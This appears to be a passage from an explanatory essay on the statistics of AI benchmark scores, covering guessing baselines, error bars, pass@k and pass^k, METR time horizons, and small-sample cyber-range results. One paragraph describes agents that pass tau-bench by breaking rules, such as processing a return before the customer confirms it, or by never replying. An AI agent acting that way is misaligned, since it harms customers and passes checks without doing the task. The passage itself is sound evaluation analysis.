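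Yauney and Mimno tried the baseline on six small language models and 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, usually with 200 prompts containing different worked examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22 per cent) it did not beat the stronger baseline, the best of the guessers. They had deliberately chosen a hard setting, with models compressed to save memory. When they reanalysed other researchers' published results, only 3 to 10 per cent of the scores above the ordinary baseline fell below the stronger one.

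Because the stronger baseline is an average, a program can beat it without achieving a statistically significant result. In the four-option example, the best of 20 guessers gets 34 or more right about 43 per cent of the time. A program would need 39 right to beat the best of 20 at the 5 per cent level. Yauney and Mimno also give a formula for the probability that the best of *t* guessers gets *k* or more right, 1 − *F*(*k* − 1)<sup>*t*</sup>, and this seems the better figure to report. It can be too strict, however, because a model often gives much the same answers to 20 similar prompts, which then amount to fewer than 20 independent tries.

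Testing the chosen prompt once on new questions avoids the problem, since the ordinary baseline then applies. Yauney and Mimno used both baselines to predict whether a chosen prompt would beat chance on new questions. The stronger baseline produced fewer false positives, but its predictions were correct slightly less often overall (79 per cent against 82), partly because most of the chosen prompts did beat chance and the ordinary baseline nearly always led to that prediction.

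Readers can't apply either remedy if they don't know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers from 2023 on this kind of prompting. Three said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those said how many times its researchers had used the questions.

### Error bars for benchmark scores

Strong models score far above chance on most multiple-choice tests, so developers usually compare them with one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the benchmark could have contained. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is:

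SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of four points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 72 to 88 per cent. The standard error formula is unreliable for very small tests. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an error of zero, whereas an exact calculation gives an interval from 83 to 100 per cent.

Related questions give less information than independent ones, just as repeated verdicts from one judge give less than independent verdicts. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller groups the questions by passage to calculate the error, it rises from 0.44 to 1.34 points for a real model. The 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

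When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent and another 83 per cent on 1,000 questions. Suppose also that on just 70 of the questions, exactly one model is right, and that the higher-scoring model is right on 50 of those. If the models were equally good, each of the 70 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.04 per cent of the time. The three-point gap is therefore almost certainly real, even though the models' separate 95 per cent intervals overlap, which makes it look like noise.

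*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a comparison of systems that work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, also prefers paired tests. It mentions the opposite case, where separate intervals don't overlap but the paired test finds no difference. That shouldn't happen with ordinary 95 per cent intervals, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but an overlap doesn't show whether there is one.

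Miller illustrates these methods with two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, but the only statistically significant difference favours Galleon, which leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions, but this lead isn't significant. It also leads by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. That lead would be significant if the 2,500 questions were independent, but the ten translations of a problem are closely related. After correcting for this, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favour to 0.7 in Galleon's, so this lead isn't significant either.

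Models often give different answers when asked the same question again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for coding agents, reports that single-run scores on one benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Researchers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so it would be a mistake to count ten answers to one question as ten questions.

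Miller also calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80 per cent power takes 969 questions if the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. The figure should be about 727, because that correlation halves the variance of the difference, whereas Miller reduces it by only a third. Both figures assume that researchers can observe each model's exact probability of a right answer. If they can't, they need about 3,600 questions when each model answers every question once, or about 1,000 when each model answers every question ten times.

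Whether to count the choice of questions as a source of error depends on the claim being made. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. They analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be reliably better at those particular questions without good evidence that it is better at science questions in general.

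### How often evaluations report uncertainty

The software package *evalci* (2026) calculates such intervals and tests using only methods that are decades old. However, most benchmark papers don't use such methods. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

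That figure is approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their average agreement across all the review's questions was 0.524 on a version of kappa that takes 1/*m* as the expected agreement, like the correction for guessing. But even if the reviewers missed as many papers as they found, two thirds of the benchmarks would still lack any measure of uncertainty.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines early research on one new class of model and finds that 12 of 27 papers with an evaluation gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. In at least seven, researchers changed the design, measure or threshold after seeing an evaluation, which, like trying extra prompts, makes a good result more likely to occur by chance.

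Outsiders often lack the details to check a score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum answer length. Only one party, either the developer or outsiders, had reported results for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Among 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may be noise.

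Uncertainty estimates can change what a leaderboard shows. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold and groups models whose ranges have a rank in common. The leading group contains 24 models with 95 per cent ranges and 13 with 80 per cent ranges. The scores therefore don't establish that the top-ranked model is the best, though a paired comparison might show that some of the 24 are better than others. The leading group is much smaller on some other benchmarks, with five models on SWE-bench Pro and three on a test of customer service for a telecoms company.

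Adding questions can make a ranking less certain. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compared 39 models. Using its public question-answering data, it could tell apart 24 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. With internal data added, the figure fell to 5 per cent. Some of the internal sets were very small, one with just 40 items, but each counted as much towards the final score as public sets with more than 800.

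### Memorised answers, shortcuts and a low bar

Statistical tests can rule out lucky guessing, but a model may also do well because its training data included the questions. McKinstry's project gathered about 80,000 yes-or-no questions from internet users, and the answers alone would fit into ten kilobytes. A table of questions and answers that passes a published yes-or-no test of a few hundred questions could fit on a 1980s home computer, unlike Block's table of conversations, which is too large to fit in the universe. A program using the smaller table would get full marks every time the test was repeated.

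Bean and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from having seen the originals. Keeping questions secret helps prevent this. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that withholds its data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

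New questions don't rule out shortcuts. Łupkowski and Jurowska describe a program by Peter Turney that chose synonyms by querying a search engine and analysing statistically which words went together. It correctly answered 59 of 80 questions (73.75 per cent) from an English test for foreign learners, where guessing among four options would average 20. It also rated "Flugly" a perfect name for a teddy bear and an awful one for a Hollywood actress. The cognitive scientist Robert French had devised questions like that to expose machines with no human experience. Turney's program was plainly not guessing and was good at choosing synonyms, but its score is no evidence that it could follow a story or write a sentence with the same words.

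Even an honest score well above the threshold may reflect very little ability. The program that got 33 of 100 four-option questions right scores about 11 per cent after correction for guessing. On a test with 10,000 such questions, a candidate who knew one answer in 75 and guessed the rest could be expected to score 26 per cent, which would be significantly better than guessing, with a one-sided p-value of about 1 per cent. A human baseline gives a better idea of how much ability a score reflects, but only 32.4 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included one.

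## Repeated attempts when AI systems carry out tasks

Guessing can earn marks on a four-option question, but random actions will almost never repair a faulty program or rebook a customer's flight. When an AI system has to complete whole tasks like these, the chance baseline is close to zero, so beating it shows very little. Researchers instead want to know how often the system succeeds and how that compares with what people can do.

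### Once in five attempts or five out of five

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two very different ways.

The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where software can test every program a model writes and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. It was intended for jobs such as customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer.

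If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95.1% |

A system that succeeds on 70 per cent of independent attempts scores 99.8 per cent if at least one of five attempts must succeed (pass@5), but 17 per cent if all five must. The first measure suits a programmer whose automatic tests can pick out one good program from five, but an airline needs the second because it can't throw away wrong bookings. The developers who announced that their crude chatbot had fooled at least one judge were in effect reporting a success on pass@5 without saying that there had been five judges.

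Yao and colleagues tested agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who may want, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow the company's written rules. Software then compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

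GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61 per cent chance of success on each attempt, pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent. If GPT-4o had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would have stayed at 61 per cent. The actual result lies between these two figures, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and failed sometimes or always on others.

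The figures in the table therefore apply only to one task, or to a set of equally hard ones. If an agent averages 70 per cent on a benchmark, its pass^5 could be anything from 17 to 70 per cent, and its pass@5 anything from 70 to 99.8 per cent.

Researchers also have to estimate these measures from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in seven out of ten. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power gives 17 per cent, but this method overstates pass^5 on average, because overestimates of the success rate raise the answer by more than underestimates lower it. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of five recorded attempts that contain only successes. Here that is 21 groups out of 252, or 8 per cent. The equivalent estimate of pass@5 is 100 per cent, because only three attempts failed, so any five include a success. Ten attempts are too few to make either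 estimate precise.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate on single attempts. The ratio is the probability that an agent that has just completed a randomly chosen task will complete it again on both of the next two attempts. The same calculation for GPT-4o's retail scores gives 25/61, so after one success it had about a 41 per cent chance of completing the same task on all of the next seven attempts. The ratio does not measure how many tasks an agent can do, since an agent that always completes a fifth of the tasks and always fails the others gets a perfect 1.

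An agent may also be recorded as succeeding without doing the task properly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can leave the database in the right state after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. An agent that never replies can also pass if the rules require it to refuse the request and the task doesn't require it to tell the customer any particular fact, because the database should then stay unchanged. The right baseline for such tasks is the score of an idle agent, which may be well above zero.

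### Reliability and average success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency over repeated runs as one part of reliability. The other parts are how well an agent copes with changed conditions, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm the failures do. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time scores 0.16.

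Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. Their consistency measure is only partly independent of accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that averages 95 per cent accuracy must score at least 0.81 for consistency. Using few runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

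Their central finding is still plausible for the models they tested, which predate the strongest ones of late 2026. It also fits the arithmetic of pass^k. Even if an agent's success rate on every task rose from 70 to 90 per cent, it would still have a 41 per cent chance of failing a given task at least once in five attempts.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks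 they complete.

To estimate the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

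METR needs many tasks because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tested it repeatedly on only one two-hour task would most likely have concluded that it always succeeds on such tasks or that it never does. Running a task six times helps measure how much the results vary on that task, but finding out whether the task is typical requires testing others.

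The choice of tasks strongly affects the estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some of the old ones. Although the models had not changed, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. Only 31 tasks in the new set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The times for the other 26 were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The model could do nearly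 every task in the set, and a test with few tasks beyond a model's limit can't locate that limit.

METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and built harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress, so ranking two recent models by their time horizons alone would be unwise.

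The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the same factor applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would not affect the growth rate, because multiplying every human time by the same number changes every model's time horizon by the same factor.

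The human times may be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. ErnestScribbler found that including people who tried and failed raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which suggests that the times are too short. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

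Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the doublings that took models through the first range represent less progress than the later ones.

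A time horizon also doesn't directly measure reliability, since by definition the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. With β = 1 in the formula, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about seven hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. With β = 0.8, those lengths would be about five hours for 80 per cent and about five minutes for 99 per cent. METR publishes 80 per cent time horizons but not 99 per cent ones, partly because the latter would depend heavily on the method and on a few faulty tasks.

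### A perfect record on one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had no deliberately planted way in, unlike earlier ones, which contained a weakness for models to find. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run.

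The number of runs was small. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

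A perfect record doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *f*, it will succeed *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten runs, this probability is 5 per cent when *f* is about 26 per cent. Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a model that fails about one time in four. (This is a one-sided limit, which suits a perfect record because the only doubt is how high the failure rate might be. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval would be 31 per cent.)

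| Successes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 out of 6 | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 26% |
| 11 out of 11 | 24% |
| 12 out of 12 | 22% |
| 59 out of 59 | 5% |
| 299 out of 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The first row applies to the tasks on which a model succeeded in all six of METR's runs, and any one of those tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. Safety engineering requires far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard under which the probability of a dangerous failure must be below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without such a failure.

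AISI's decision to leave out the interrupted run is reasonable, because the cause had nothing to do with the model. But the sample is so small that counting this run as a failure would have raised the highest failure rate compatible with GPT-6 Astra's results from 24 to 34 per cent. Evaluators should decide beforehand which interruptions count as failures, since a crash caused by the agent is a real failure.

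Twelve runs are enough to show that the new models are better than the old one at this task. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three times, randomly assigning 12 successes and three failures to the runs would give it all three failures in only one of 455 cases. Small samples work well for distinguishing a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly never does.

Ten attempts per version are too few to detect smaller improvements reliably. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in an earlier AISI range, "The Last Ones", a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about 26 per cent of the time.

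The exact success rate may not matter much to someone worried about attacks, because an attacker needs only one success. The relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a 30 per cent chance on each attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a failed one may alert defenders, who can then fix the weakness. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

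All 12 runs also took place on the same network, so more runs there would narrow the range for Zero Energy but wouldn't show how the model would do against another company's defences. A set-up error on this network gave the models extra access at the start. Repeating the test can't average out that error, because it affected the test conditions.

The five hours in the headline of Constantin's article was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, the 59 successful runs needed to bring the limit below 5 per cent would cost roughly $10,000 in model usage. That seems affordable for a government institute, at least for results that may influence decisions about a model's release.

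### Winning a forecasting tournament

Forecasting is another task in which one result shows very little. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest covered many questions, so winning took much more than one lucky prediction. But the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, just as the best score among 20 people guessing on a multiple-choice test would be.

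The result is more surprising if AI systems made up a small share of the entrants. If all the entrants were equally skilled and a fifth were AI systems, AI would take both top places by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If half were AI systems, this would happen about 25 per cent of the time. Two systems built on the same language model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second place would add less evidence than the first.

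Metaculus, the platform that runs the contest, separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

These results are compatible. Two AI systems can finish first and second among all entrants even if AI systems in general, or a team of good ones, are no better than professionals. The team comparison is better evidence of how AI compares with skilled people, because both teams answered the same questions and neither score was simply the highest in a large field. But as in the imitation game, a tie doesn't prove equality, and the range of differences consistent with the data would be more informative.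 The fall from 20 points to almost nothing is a much clearer finding.

### When one success is enough

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

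One proof of the conjecture is enough to rule out luck, because a capable system is vastly more likely than an incapable one to produce a long proof that a mechanical checker accepts. A fooled judge is weak evidence because bad chatbots fool judges too. In the earlier example, a good imitator was only about 2.2 times as likely as a crude chatbot to win a game.

Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system can find proofs of this difficulty, and that a capable system would succeed in 1 per cent of its attempts, while an incapable one would find a valid proof by chance once in a billion attempts. A capable system is then ten million times as likely to succeed on any given attempt, so one success should raise the reader's probability from 0.1 per cent to about 99.99 per cent. The one-in-a-billion rate is invented and probably far too high. Even so, two people who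 began with very different opinions would both end up nearly certain that the system is capable, which one Turing Test verdict could not achieve.

Besides luck, a system without ability can succeed by copying, as Block's machine does when it looks up its replies. Copying doesn't explain the success here, because there was no proof to copy. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

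The same reasoning applies to Zero Energy. A model is very unlikely to break into a hardened network by typing commands at random, so GPT-6.2 Astra's first success was already strong evidence that it could break in under those conditions. The other 11 runs helped estimate how often it would succeed.

One proof is not enough to answer that second question, because it could have come from a system that proves one in every thousand famous conjectures it attempts or from one that proves half of them. In the calculation above, the reader became almost certain that the system was capable, even though a capable system failed 99 per cent of the time.

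Low reliability does little harm in mathematics when Lean can check the results. Researchers can run a system thousands of times and keep the proof that works, so pass@k is the natural measure, and failed attempts mainly waste computing time. A doctor or an airline using an AI system often has no such checker. They may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one until someone has acted on it, so the success rate on a single attempt matters far more than the best result in a thousand.

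To measure how reliably a system proves theorems, researchers would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, fix the number of attempts and the computing budget for each, and publish the failures along with the proofs. The problems would also have to be representative of the ones the researchers care about, because a list of conjectures that turned out to have short proofs would make a system look more reliable than it is.
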